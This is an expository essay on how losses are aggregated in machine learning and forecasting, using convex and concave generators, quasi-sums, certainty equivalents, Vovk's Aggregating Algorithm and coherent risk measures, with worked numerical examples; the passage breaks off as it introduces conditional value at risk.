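# Risk attitudes in the aggregation of losses: convex and concave transformations and aversion to extreme losses

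## Losses, aggregation and attitudes to risk

In machine learning and forecasting, a loss is a non-negative number that measures how bad a prediction was, with zero for a perfect prediction. A learner, which may be a person or an algorithm, makes many predictions and incurs a loss on each. For example, a weather service issues a forecast every day, and an image classifier labels thousands of pictures. To compare two learners, or to train one, we have to combine the losses into a single number. This is called aggregation, and the usual method is to take the sum or the average.

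*Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) treats the average as only one property of a distribution of losses, and lists cases in which a learner with the best average can still do badly, for instance on a small minority class or when a rare catastrophe occurs. One remedy is to apply an increasing function to each loss before adding them. A convex function, whose slope rises, gives large losses disproportionately more weight, while a concave function, whose slope falls, gives them disproportionately less. Economists, and more recently machine learning researchers, interpret a convex function as expressing risk aversion and a concave one as expressing risk seeking.

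### Two predictors with the same total

Suppose predictor A has losses (2, 2, 2, 2) over four rounds and predictor B has losses (0, 0, 0, 8). If the loss is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, then A gave the actual outcome a probability of about 13.5% in every round. B gave it a probability of 100% in the first three rounds and about 0.03% in the fourth.

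Both predictors have a total loss of 8, so they tie under a plain sum. If the judge squares each loss before adding, A has 16 and B has 64, so A wins. If the judge takes square roots instead, A has 5.66 and B has 2.83, so B wins.

The function that does the bending is the generator, written u. It is continuous and increasing, and u(0) = 0, so a perfect prediction still costs nothing. Sums of squares and sums of roots are not on the scale of the original losses, so the usual next step is to undo the bending at the end. The result is the quasi-sum:

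Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = u⁻¹( u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ) )

Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation*, derive this form from a short list of axioms. With u(x) = x it is the plain sum, and with u(x) = x² it is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. If one divides the transformed sum by the number of losses before undoing the bending, one gets the quasi-arithmetic mean:

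M(x₁, …, xₙ) = u⁻¹( [u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ)] / n )

Pasteczka (2018), in *On a lattice-like property of quasi-arithmetic means*, traces these means to several papers published at nearly the same time in the 1920s and 1930s.

| Generator | Predictor | Sum of transformed losses | Quasi-sum | Quasi-arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² (convex) | A | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| x² (convex) | B | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| x (linear) | A | 8 | 8 | 2 |
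| x (linear) | B | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| √x (concave) | A | 5.66 | 32 | 2 |
| √x (concave) | B | 2.83 | 8 | 0.5 |

The quasi-sum and the quasi-arithmetic mean rank two predictors the same way whenever both predictors have the same number of losses. The mean is obtained from the same transformed sum as the quasi-sum, and neither dividing by a fixed n nor applying the increasing function u⁻¹ changes the order. With unequal numbers of losses, the rankings can differ even for the plain sum and average. For example, ten losses of 1 have a larger sum than four losses of 2, but a smaller average. The choice between the two depends mostly on the setting. As Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues point out, work on a fixed data set tends to use averages, which return c when every loss is c, while work on prediction round by round tends to use sums, which allow finer statements about how far a learner falls behind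 its competitors.

The quasi-sum column can mislead, because an aggregation averse to extreme losses need not raise the score of the predictor with the extreme loss. B scores 8, its plain total, under every generator, because its three zeros add nothing and u⁻¹ undoes u. A's score falls to 4 under the square and rises to 32 under the root. The square is averse to extreme losses because it ranks A ahead of B, even though the Euclidean norm looks lenient because it never exceeds the plain sum of the losses. The aversion depends on this order and not on the size of either total, so nothing follows from comparing the 32 of one generator with the 4 of another.

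Each loss's share of the total does change with the generator. In the pair (1, 3), the larger loss makes up 75% of the plain sum, 90% of the sum of squares and about 63% of the sum of square roots.

### Certainty equivalents and Jensen's inequality

To speak of risk one needs an uncertain loss. Call it X, and write E for the average over its possible values. The certainty equivalent of X is the sure loss that the learner finds exactly as bad as X. If the learner judges uncertain losses by the average of u, the certainty equivalent is

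CE(X) = u⁻¹( E[u(X)] )

A learner is risk averse when the certainty equivalent is above the average loss, and risk seeking when it is below. A sure loss of c has certainty equivalent c for every generator.

Predictor B can be treated as a lottery with a three in four chance of no loss and a one in four chance of a loss of 8. Its certainty equivalent is its quasi-arithmetic mean, which is 4 under the square, 2 under the plain sum and 0.5 under the root. The average loss is 2, so the learner using the square is risk averse, the one using the plain sum is risk neutral and the one using the root is risk seeking. Treating four rounds that actually took place as four equally likely outcomes is a contestable extra step, but the terms of risk attitude don't apply without it.

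The general fact behind these numbers is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For a convex u,

u( E[X] ) ≤ E[ u(X) ]

If the generator u is convex, applying it to the average loss gives no more than averaging the transformed losses, that is, u(E[X]) ≤ E[u(X)]. This holds because a straight line joining two points on a convex curve never lies below the curve between them. For example, if u(x) = x² and the losses 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average loss is 2 and u(2) = 4, while the average of u(1) = 1 and u(3) = 9 is 5. Since u⁻¹ is increasing, applying it to both sides preserves the order and gives E[X] ≤ CE(X), so the certainty equivalent is never below the average loss. For a concave generator, both inequalities are reversed. If u is strictly convex or strictly concave, the two sides are equal only when the loss is certain.

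By the standard criterion, which Pasteczka gives, the mean from an increasing generator g is at least the mean from an increasing generator f on every list exactly when g is a convex function of f. Setting f(x) = x gives the converse, that a generator is risk averse or neutral on every list only if it is convex.

The same criterion determines whether one learner is more risk averse than another. *New Jensen-type inequalities and their applications* (2020) restates the economist John Pratt's definition for losses. The first learner is more risk averse if, whenever it prefers an uncertain loss to a sure one, the second does too. A learner prefers an uncertain loss to a sure loss c when its certainty equivalent is below c, so the definition means that the first learner's certainty equivalent for any uncertain loss is never lower than the second's.

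### How strong is the aversion?

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the gap between certainty equivalent and average, but not its size. For small risks two Taylor expansions give the size as well. Write the uncertain loss as X = m + e, where m is the average loss and e is a fluctuation with mean zero and variance v. Write the certainty equivalent as m + π. The premium π is the extra sure loss that the learner would accept in order to be rid of the fluctuation. By definition,

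u(m + π) = E[ u(m + e) ]

On the left, to first order, u(m + π) ≈ u(m) + π u′(m). On the right one has to go to second order, because the first-order term is u′(m) times the mean of e, which is zero. This leaves E[u(m + e)] ≈ u(m) + ½ v u″(m). (The left side can stop early because π is itself about the size of v, so its square is negligible.) Setting the two equal and solving for π gives

CE(X) ≈ m + ½ v · u″(m) / u′(m)

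The ratio u″/u′ is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, in the form that suits losses. It is named after Kenneth Arrow and Pratt. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1992) is a reprint of a 1964 paper. Doubling u doubles its second derivative but changes no ranking or certainty equivalent. Dividing by u′, which also doubles, keeps the coefficient the same. According to Pasteczka, two smooth generators produce the same mean exactly when their coefficients are equal everywhere.

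The losses (1, 3) have average 2 and variance 1, which makes the approximation easy to check. For u(x) = x² the coefficient is 2/(2x) = 1/x, which is one half at the average, so the formula gives 2 + ½ · 1 · ½ = 2.25. The exact value is the square root of 5, or 2.236. The exponential generator u(x) = exp(x/2) − 1 has a coefficient of one half at every loss, so the approximation is again 2.25. The exact value is 2.240, so the two generators give nearly the same result for losses near the average.

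The formula is less reliable for predictor B, whose losses have an average of 2 and a variance of 12, because it is meant for small fluctuations and B has a loss of 8 among zeros. Under the square, the formula gives 5, but the exact answer is 4. Under the root, it gives the exact answer, 0.5, but only by coincidence. For the losses (0, 4), the formula under the root gives 1.5, while the exact answer is 1.

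The coefficient u″/u′ is still useful for large risks. By the version of Pasteczka's criterion for smooth generators, a generator with a larger coefficient at every loss has a larger mean on every list, however spread out the losses are. For a power generator xᵖ the coefficient is (p − 1)/x, so raising p always increases aversion. For the losses (1, 3), the certainty equivalent is 2.24 with the square, 2.41 with the cube and 2.80 with the tenth power, the highest power that Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues try in their experiments. It approaches 3, the worst loss, as p grows.

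The average loss plus a multiple of its variance can also serve as a criterion in its own right. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) obtains it exactly from the optimized certainty equivalent, which is the minimum over a of a + E[φ(L − a)], where L is the loss and φ is a penalty function. With φ(z) = z + βz², the best a is the average loss, and the minimum is the average plus β times the variance. Here too, the choice of penalty function sets how risk averse the decision maker is.

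### Gains and losses

Economics textbooks represent risk aversion by a concave function, applied to gains. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), a survey of decision making over time, starts from the choice between a 5% chance of 1,000 and a sure 50. Both average 50, but most people take the sure 50.

Suppose a person values gains by their square root, which is concave. The certainty equivalent of a 5% chance of gaining 1,000 is then (0.05 × √1000)² = 2.5, so this person is strongly risk averse and would swap that chance for a sure 2.5. If the 1,000 is a loss and the generator is still the square root, the certainty equivalent is again 2.5. A 5% chance of losing 1,000 is then no worse than losing 2.5 for certain, and the person would refuse to pay even 3 for full insurance. With the square as generator, the same risk is as bad as a sure loss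 of about 224.

Carrying a risk attitude over from losses to gains requires reflecting the function as well as the numbers. If a loss x is treated as a gain g = −x, the corresponding utility is U(g) = −u(−g). This function is increasing, and it is concave exactly when u is convex, because U''(g) = −u''(−g). For example, the losses (1, 3) become the gains (−1, −3), the squared loss becomes the utility −g², and the certainty equivalent changes from 2.236 to −2.236. As Pasteczka notes, the same sign change holds for every quasi-arithmetic mean.

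This explains why the Arrow-Pratt coefficient has two forms. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, follow Pratt in writing it as −u″/u′, because their u is a utility of wealth. For losses, the coefficient has no minus sign, and a positive value still means aversion. When Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz move from rewards to costs, they likewise replace a concave function to maximize with a convex function to minimize. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues warn that convex and concave are reversed in a 1970 paper on probability scores by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, again because of the sign.

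### Three views of the curve

The mathematics of aggregation is agreed, but there are three views of how it relates to attitudes to risk. The first comes from expected utility theory and treats the curve u as the learner's dislike of loss. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call u a negative utility and conclude that the type of aggregation captures the forecaster's attitude to risk. The second comes from the theory of coherent risk measures in finance. It leaves the size of each loss unchanged and represents the attitude to risk by putting extra weight on the worst outcomes. A certainty equivalent is generally not a risk measure in this sense because, as *Submodular risk measures* (2026) notes, adding a fixed amount to every loss need not raise the certainty equivalent by that amount. The third view is that the mathematics implies no attitude to risk, since summing u(x) is just summing a different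 loss, which one might have chosen from the start. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues concede this equivalence, calling it "a matter of perspective" whether one sums the transformed loss or takes the quasi-sum of the original.

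## First view: the curve is the learner's dislike of loss

Expected utility theory describes a person who assigns a number, called its utility, to every outcome and prefers the uncertain prospect with the highest average utility. On this view, the generator u(x) measures how much the learner dislikes a loss of x, and the learner prefers the prospect with the lowest average dislike. A convex u means the learner minds an increase in loss from 7 to 8 more than one from 0 to 1. The best argument for this reading is a theorem about averages from around 1930, which derives a utility function without assuming one.

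### Means and certainty equivalents in the 1930s

Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, trace the theorem to a debate about means and certainty equivalents in which Andrey Kolmogorov, Bruno de Finetti and, in a sense, Frank Ramsey took part. In 1821, Augustin-Louis Cauchy had required only that a mean lie between the smallest and the largest of the numbers. In 1929, Oscar Chisini proposed choosing a quantity that matters, such as the sum of squares, and defining the mean as the single value that could replace every number without changing that quantity. The losses 1 and 7 have a sum of squares of 50, as do two losses of 5, so the mean of 1 and 7 is 5. De Finetti objected that this definition was too permissive, since for some quantities the "mean" lies outside the range of the numbers.

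In 1930 Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently found conditions that exclude such cases. Marichal (1998) lists the conditions in *On an axiomatization of the quasi-arithmetic mean values without the symmetry axiom*. The mean must be continuous, increase whenever any one of the numbers increases, not depend on the order of the numbers, and equal x when every number is x. It must also be associative, meaning that replacing each number in a subset with the subset's mean leaves the mean of the whole list unchanged. Kolmogorov and Nagumo proved that a rule for lists of every length meets these conditions exactly when it is a quasi-arithmetic mean given by some continuous and strictly monotonic function.

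Associativity is the most demanding condition. It requires that replacing some of the losses by their own average leave the overall average unchanged. A learner who averages squares can replace the losses 1 and 7 by 5 and 5, whether the third loss on the list is 0 or 100. The median is not associative. The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, but replacing 1 and 9 by their own median, 5, changes the median of the list to 5. The largest loss is associative, but it doesn't always rise when a smaller loss rises. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the most extreme aversion, in which only the worst loss counts, although averaging high powers of the losses comes as close to it as one likes.

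De Finetti extended the theorem in 1931 from lists to probability distributions, which is what a theory of risk needs. Cifarelli and Regazzini, in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (1996), explain how he applied it to choice. Suppose a person assigns every gamble a certainty equivalent, values a sure amount at that amount, always values a gamble with better chances more highly, and is associative, meaning that replacing one part of a gamble with another part of equal value leaves the gamble's value unchanged. Then there is a continuous, increasing function φ such that the person values every gamble X at φ⁻¹(E[φ(X)]). This function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. For a generator of losses u, the condition u(0) = 0 fixes the zero.

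John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern arrived at the same formula in the 1940s from axioms about preferences. Their central axiom, independence, requires that a person who finds two prospects equally bad still find them equally bad after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third prospect. A learner who averages squared losses finds a sure loss of 5 as bad as an even chance of losing 1 or 7. By independence, a 10% chance of losing 5 must then be as bad as a 5% chance of losing 1 together with a 5% chance of losing 7, and it is, since the average square is 2.5 in both cases. De Finetti's associativity expresses the same idea in terms of certainty equivalents, and Cifarelli and Regazzini conclude that his theorem leads to von Neumann and Morgenstern's main result, more than a decade before them.

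De Finetti also had a procedure for measuring the curve. To apply it to losses between 0 and 8, one first asks the learner which sure loss is as bad as a coin toss between the two. If the answer is 5.66, then u(5.66) lies halfway between u(0) and u(8). One then asks the same about a coin toss between 5.66 and 8, and an answer of 6.93 places u(6.93) three quarters of the way from u(0) to u(8). A learner whose u is the square would give these answers. The first answer would be 4 with the plain sum and 2 with the square root. The procedure matters a good deal to anyone who takes u to be a real attitude, because it means that one can discover u by asking about gambles, before aggregating any losses.

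The theorem doesn't settle which curve to use, and Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *What Does the "Mean" Really Mean?*, complain that Kolmogorov and Nagumo say hardly anything about what it should be. Expected utility offers a way to choose. *The Well-meaning Economist* (2019), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, describes a government that pays for health care and is indifferent between two flu patients who cost $5,000 each and two who cost $3,000 and $7,000. A linear curve suits that government, but a convex one would suit it better if a $7,000 bill forced it to close a ward.

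### Four axioms for adding up losses

The theorem of the 1930s concerns means, but a learner who predicts round after round needs a running total. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues derive one from four axioms. Continuity means that a tiny change in a loss produces a tiny change in the total. Monotonicity means that a higher loss in any round gives a strictly higher total. Associativity means that the grouping of the losses doesn't affect the total, so one can total the first week and the second week separately and then combine the two. Loss compatibility means that a list of zeros has total zero.

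This associativity condition differs from Kolmogorov and Nagumo's. Ordinary averages violate it: averaging 1 and 2, then averaging the result with 3, gives 2.25, whereas averaging 2 and 3 first, then averaging the result with 1, gives 1.75. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call it the most contested of their axioms, and a discounted sum, which gives older losses less weight, also violates it.

Associativity reduces the whole problem to combining two losses at a time. Write x ∘ y for the total of x and y. János Aczél proved in 1948 that every continuous, strictly increasing and associative operation of this kind has the form

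x ∘ y = u⁻¹( u(x) + u(y) )

To see why, we can build u like a ruler. The loss 1 gets the mark 1, 1 ∘ 1 gets the mark 2, and 1 ∘ 1 ∘ 1 gets the mark 3, which is unambiguous because the grouping doesn't matter. By continuity there is some loss h with h ∘ h = 1, and it gets the mark one half. Further halving makes the marks as fine as we like, and u(x) is the mark at x. Combining two losses then adds their marks. If 1 ∘ 1 is √2 and 1 ∘ 1 ∘ 1 is √3, the marks 2 and 3 are at √2 and √3, which matches u(x) = x². Loss compatibility gives u(0) = u(0) + u(0), so u(0) = 0. Adding one loss at a time extends the formula to lists of any length, which gives the quasi-sum.

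A quasi-sum also needs an unbounded generator u. If u is 0.6 at one loss and 0.9 at another, it must be 1.5 at their total, and no such total exists if u never reaches 1.5. A bounded generator can still define a quasi-arithmetic mean, because an average of values of u always lies between values that u takes.

### Prediction with expert advice

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues then apply the quasi-sum to prediction with expert advice. In each round, several experts announce forecasts, the learner sees them and announces its own, and the outcome then determines the loss of each expert and the learner. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the best expert's total loss. The learner aims to keep its regret small for every possible sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about how they arise.

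Vladimir Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, from 1990, does this in three steps. It keeps a weight for each expert, equal at the start, and after each round multiplies the weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is a positive number called the learning rate. Before the next round it computes a target loss for each possible outcome:

target = −(1/η) · ln( weighted average of exp(−η × expert's loss) )

The set of targets, one per outcome, is called a pseudo-prediction because it may not correspond to any forecast. In the third step, the learner looks for an actual forecast whose loss under each outcome is no higher than the target for that outcome. If such a forecast exists whatever the experts' predictions and weights, the loss is mixable at rate η.

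Suppose two experts with equal weights give rain probabilities of 90% and 50%, the loss is log loss, and η = 1. Then exp(−loss) is the probability the expert gave the outcome. The target is −ln 0.7 if it rains and −ln 0.3 if it stays dry, and a forecast of 70% meets both targets exactly. If it rains, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, as they would be under Bayes' rule.

Mixability can also fail, for example when the loss is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and dry as 0. If one expert announces 100% and the other 0%, with equal weights and η = 1, the target is 0.38 for both outcomes. But any forecast p loses 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't, so one of the two losses is at least 0.5, which is above the target. The target stays below 0.5 at every learning rate, so a smaller rate doesn't help. With the squared difference, known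 as the Brier score, a forecast can meet the target for the same pair of experts. At η = 2 the target is 0.283 for both outcomes, and a forecast of 50% loses 0.25 either way.

When the loss is mixable, the regret is at most ln(n)/η for any number of rounds, where n is the number of experts. Because the weights multiply from round to round, the targets over all the rounds add up to −(1/η) times the logarithm of the average, over the experts, of exp(−η × expert's total loss). That average is at least 1/n times the best expert's term, so the targets add up to at most the best expert's total loss plus ln(n)/η. The learner's total loss is never more than the sum of the targets, so the same bound applies to it. Vovk also showed that in the worst case no other learner can guarantee better constants.

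### Changing the generator

To handle another generator, Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues apply u to every loss and run the same algorithm on the transformed losses. The old guarantee then holds for the sum of u(loss), and undoing u on both sides gives

Q(learner) ≤ u⁻¹( u(Q(best expert)) + ln(n)/η )

Suppose there are 9 experts, u(x) = x², η = 0.5, and the best expert's losses have a Euclidean norm of 10. If the transformed loss is mixable at η = 0.5, the learner's losses have a norm of at most √(100 + 4.39), or about 10.22. The absolute loss, for example, meets this condition because its square is the Brier score. An expert who announces 50% in each of 400 rounds has an absolute loss of 0.5 every time and hence a norm of 10. At η = 2, the rate that Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues give for the Brier score, the bound falls to 10.05.

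The same generator can fail with log loss. Suppose two experts with equal weights announce 100% and 90% for rain, and η = 0.5. The learner has to announce at least 92.8% to meet the target for rain, but at most 92.5% to meet the target for a dry day. No forecast does both, so the square of log loss isn't mixable at this rate. At any lower rate, the same conflict arises with experts who are even closer to certainty. A low enough rate does work if the game keeps every forecast a fixed distance away from 0% and 100%.

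Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues give examples of generators that create mixability and others that destroy it. The absolute loss isn't mixable at any learning rate, but the generator −ln(1 − x) turns it into log loss, which is mixable. The square root turns the Brier score, which is mixable, into the absolute loss. The generator (1 − exp(−x))² turns log loss into the Brier score, and both are mixable. Convexity alone therefore doesn't determine how a generator affects mixability. The convex generators −ln(1 − x) and x² both make the absolute loss mixable, but x² makes log loss non-mixable.

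Losses that aren't mixable have a weaker guarantee, in which a constant c of at least 1 multiplies both the best expert's transformed total and the term ln(n)/η. A c of 1.1 would raise the 10.22 to about 10.72, and the gap here grows with the best expert's loss. The constant can also be infinite, and then there is no guarantee.

After each loss, the algorithm multiplies an expert's weight by a factor that depends on u. With η = 1 this factor is f(x) = exp(−u(x)), which Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call the weighting profile. It equals 1 for a perfect forecast and falls towards 0 as the loss grows. The next table gives the share of its weight that an expert keeps at η = 0.5, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

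| Loss in the round | √x (concave) | x (linear) | x² (convex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 85% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 78% | 88% |
| 1 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 42% | 22% | 1% |

Under the square, the algorithm gives a good expert almost the same weight as an excellent one, and a single loss of 3 removes nearly all of an expert's weight. Under the root, the weights of good and excellent experts differ much more, and an expert with a loss of 3 keeps 42% of its weight. If the experts are the predictors A, with losses (2, 2, 2, 2), and B, with losses (0, 0, 0, 8), then after four rounds A has about 26 billion times B's weight under the square. B has about four times A's weight under the root, and the two have equal weight under the plain sum.

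Vovk argued that log loss is fundamental because whether a loss is mixable depends on how its curvature compares with that of log loss. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues reply that this holds only for the plain sum. With another generator, the comparison is between u(loss) and log loss, so a loss that fails the test under one aggregation can pass it under another.

### Curves as attitudes

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues interpret u as a negative utility, convex for those who avoid risk and concave for those who take it. For this they cite a 1970 paper by Winkler and Murphy, who applied a nonlinear utility to a forecaster's score and found that such a forecaster can have a reason to report something other than its honest probability. In the weather experiment by Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues, convex generators led to fewer extreme losses, which fits their interpretation.

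If u describes the learner's attitude to loss, the ratio u″/u′ shows how that attitude differs between families of generators. For the powers xᵖ the ratio is (p − 1)/x, which moves toward zero as losses grow, so the learner cares less about a fluctuation of the same size around a larger loss. Under the square, for example, the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 1 or 3 exceeds the average by 0.236, but for an even chance of 9 or 11 the excess is only 0.050. With p below 1 the ratio is negative and tends to minus infinity as the loss goes to zero, so a concave power represents an extreme preference for perfect predictions.

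The exponential generators have a constant ratio. They have the form

u(x) = (exp(tx) − 1)/t

for a number t other than zero, the tilt, and u″/u′ = t at every loss. With a tilt of one half, the excess is 0.240 whether the loss is 1 or 3 or whether it is 9 or 11. The certainty equivalent that belongs to an exponential generator is the entropic risk:

CE(X) = (1/t) · ln E[exp(tX)]

The entropic risk is risk averse when the tilt t is positive and risk seeking when t is negative, and it approaches the average loss as t goes to zero. Machine learning researchers also call it the tilted loss. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues mention a 2023 paper by Tian Li, Ahmad Beirami, Maziar Sanjabi and Virginia Smith that uses it in place of the average loss when training models.

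A construction from a proof in *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) shows how differently learners with different tilts can judge the same loss. Let the loss be k with probability 1/k and zero otherwise, so that the average is always 1. For k = 10, the entropic risk is 7.70 at a tilt of 1 and 0.105 at a tilt of −1. For k = 100, it is 95.4 and 0.010. As k grows, the risk increases without limit for a learner with a positive tilt and approaches zero for a learner with a negative tilt.

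The exponential generator is bounded when the tilt is negative but not when it is positive, so a negative tilt gives no quasi-sum. At a tilt of −1, the losses 1 and 3 have transformed values of 0.632 and 0.950, which add up to 1.582, but no loss has a transformed value above 1. The weighting profile also fails. At η = 1 an expert keeps at least 37% of its weight in every round, however large its loss, and Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues require that share to go to zero as the loss grows. A risk seeker who works with running totals needs an unbounded concave generator, such as the square root or ln(1 + x).

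The ordinary Aggregating Algorithm nevertheless uses entropic risk with a negative tilt. Its target loss is the entropic risk, at tilt −η, of picking an expert at random according to the weights. The expected loss of such a pick is the weighted average of the experts' losses, and a negative tilt always puts the target at or below that average. The targets are hard to meet because the learner has to find a forecast that is better than a random pick by an amount that grows with η.

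### The case for a concave curve

A concave curve makes a learner risk seeking, and it can accurately describe how much harm losses do. Suppose an astronomer uses predictions to point a telescope at a moving object. A slightly wrong prediction puts the object off-centre in the image, while a badly wrong one puts it outside the field of view, and then it makes no difference whether the miss was by two fields or by twenty. The harm levels off as the error grows, so a learner making these predictions should accept an occasional wild miss in exchange for more exact hits. The square root also flattens as the loss grows, so reducing a loss from 0.01 to 0 counts as much as reducing one from 100 to about 98. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues describe the risk taker as someone who accepts extreme losses and is looking for the perfect predictor.

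There is also evidence that people often seek risk when they face losses. For their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble has the larger average loss, 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains, 80% chose the sure 3,000. The common assumption that people dislike risk rests mostly on gains and doesn't hold for losses. Anyone who wants u to represent a typical person's dislike of loss therefore has some reason to make it concave.

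It is less clear how much reason there is, because Kahneman and Tversky's theory has two ingredients: a value function that is concave in the size of the loss, and decision weights that replace the probabilities, making small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less. With ordinary probabilities, a power generator makes the 80% gamble preferable only if the exponent is below about 0.78. In a 1992 paper Tversky and Kahneman estimated a typical exponent of 0.88. With that exponent alone, the gamble would be as bad as a sure loss of about 3,100 and people should turn it down, so the decision weights are needed to explain why they take it.

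Small probabilities make the difficulty worse. Offered a sure loss of 5 or a one in a thousand chance of losing 5,000, 83% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents took the sure loss. The expected losses are equal, so every strictly concave generator favours the gamble, and the respondents' choice calls for a convex one. People make the same kind of choice when they buy insurance. No single convex or concave curve fits both this result and the preference for the 80% gamble. Decision weights can account for the pattern, but a person who uses them violates independence, so the theorems of de Finetti and of von Neumann and Morgenstern no longer apply to that person. The experiments therefore support a concave attitude to losses but count against expected utility as a description of behaviour. A defender can answer that the theory is about how a learner ought to choose, but then most people's choice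 of the 80% gamble is no argument for a concave u.

### Axioms for losses and axioms for choice

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues themselves object to this reading, warning that axioms for aggregating losses "should not be conflated" with axioms for decision behaviour. They acknowledge the connection that Muliere and Parmigiani describe, but hold that the two kinds of axiom serve different goals. They are right that the quasi-sum does not by itself imply a risk attitude, because their four axioms concern lists of losses that have already happened and involve no probabilities or preferences between gambles.

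A learner can accept the four axioms with u(x) = x, perhaps because its losses are sums of money that the bank adds up, and still pay 300 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 5,000, which is an average loss of 250. This learner is risk-averse even though its u is linear. The axioms allow this because they determine only how the learner adds up losses after they occur. The Aggregating Algorithm doesn't link u to the learner's attitude to risk either. Its guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes, so the learner never needs to assign probabilities to them or maximize an expected utility.

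The expected utility reading has to rest on de Finetti's theorem instead. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) gives a modern version, in which a certainty equivalent must also be law invariant, meaning that two prospects with the same probabilities of the same losses have the same value. If a learner's judgments about gambles satisfy these conditions, they determine a curve, which one can find by asking about coin tosses, as above. If the learner then chooses to total its losses with that same curve, the aggregation expresses its attitude to risk. That choice is sensible when each round is a draw from the same lottery and the number of rounds is fixed, since the quasi-sum then ranks predictors in the same order as the average of u. Someone who picks the square because it makes a loss mixable or is easy to differentiate has not made that choice,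 so the convexity of the curve is no evidence of how that person feels about risk.

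## Second view: weigh the worst outcomes and leave the losses alone

A learner can dislike risk without treating large losses as disproportionately bad. A bank may count a loss of 10 million as ten times as bad as a loss of 1 million and still want its decisions to depend mostly on the bad cases. This view comes from finance, where regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold against an uncertain loss by using a risk measure, a rule that turns the loss into an amount of money. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called the measures that have them coherent.

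### Four axioms

Write R(X) for the risk of an uncertain loss X. Gains count as negative losses, so X may fall below zero.

Monotonicity means that if X is no greater than Y in every case, then R(X) ≤ R(Y). Some popular rules break it. For example, the average plus twice the standard deviation is 6 for an even chance of losing 0 or 4, but only 4 for a sure loss of 4, even though the gamble never loses more than 4.

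Translation equivariance means that R(X + c) = R(X) + c for every constant c. If R(X) is the capital that a bank should hold, then setting aside R(X) in cash should leave a position with zero risk, and this axiom guarantees that it does.

Positive homogeneity means that R(λX) = λR(X) for every positive λ. One reason to accept it is that converting dollars into yen should convert the risk at the same rate. The axiom also implies that doubling a position doubles its risk, which Artzner and colleagues justified on the grounds that two copies of the same position don't diversify each other. This is the easiest axiom to doubt, because a bank may be unable to sell a very large holding quickly, so doubling the holding may more than double the risk. The weaker theory of convex risk measures does without the axiom.

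Subadditivity means that R(X + Y) ≤ R(X) + R(Y). Two positions may partly offset each other, so holding them together should not create extra risk. The axiom matters because it excludes value at risk, which was the standard measure in banking for many years. Value at risk at the 5% level is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in no more than 5% of cases. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a value at risk of 0. The pair loses at least 100 in 7.84% of cases, so its value at risk is 100. The bank could cut its capital requirement from 100 to 0 by putting each loan in a separate subsidiary.

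### The worst expected loss over a set of distributions

The four axioms together determine the form of the measure. For every coherent risk measure there is a set 𝒬 of probability distributions over the possible cases such that

R(X) = the maximum, over all Q in 𝒬, of E_Q[X]

where E_Q is the average loss when Q gives the probabilities. A stress test has the same form: the risk manager draws up several scenarios, computes the expected loss under each, and reports the largest.

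A worst expected loss satisfies the axioms. If every loss rises, no expectation falls. Adding c to all losses adds c to every expectation, and multiplying the losses by a positive λ multiplies every expectation by λ. For subadditivity, under the distribution that is worst for X + Y, the expected loss from X is at most R(X) and the expected loss from Y is at most R(Y), so R(X + Y) is at most R(X) + R(Y).

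Conversely, any risk measure that satisfies all four axioms is the largest expected loss over some set of probabilities. Suppose there are finitely many cases. By a standard result of convex analysis, a subadditive and positively homogeneous function is the maximum of all the linear functions that never exceed it. A linear function of the losses is a weighted sum, and the other two axioms make its weights probabilities. Monotonicity rules out negative weights. If one case had a weight of −0.1, then a gain of 1 in that case and nothing elsewhere would have a weighted sum of +0.1, which would exceed its risk, because monotonicity keeps that risk at or below zero. Translation equivariance makes the weights add up to 1, because a sure loss of 1 has risk 1, a sure gain of 1 has risk −1, and the weighted sum can't exceed either. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*,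 give the same correspondence for infinitely many cases, under a further technical condition.

The only remaining choice is the set of distributions. If the set contains a single distribution, the measure is the expected loss under that distribution, and if it contains every possible distribution, the measure is the largest loss that can occur.

### Conditional value at risk by hand

The best-known measure between these extremes is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, replaced value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

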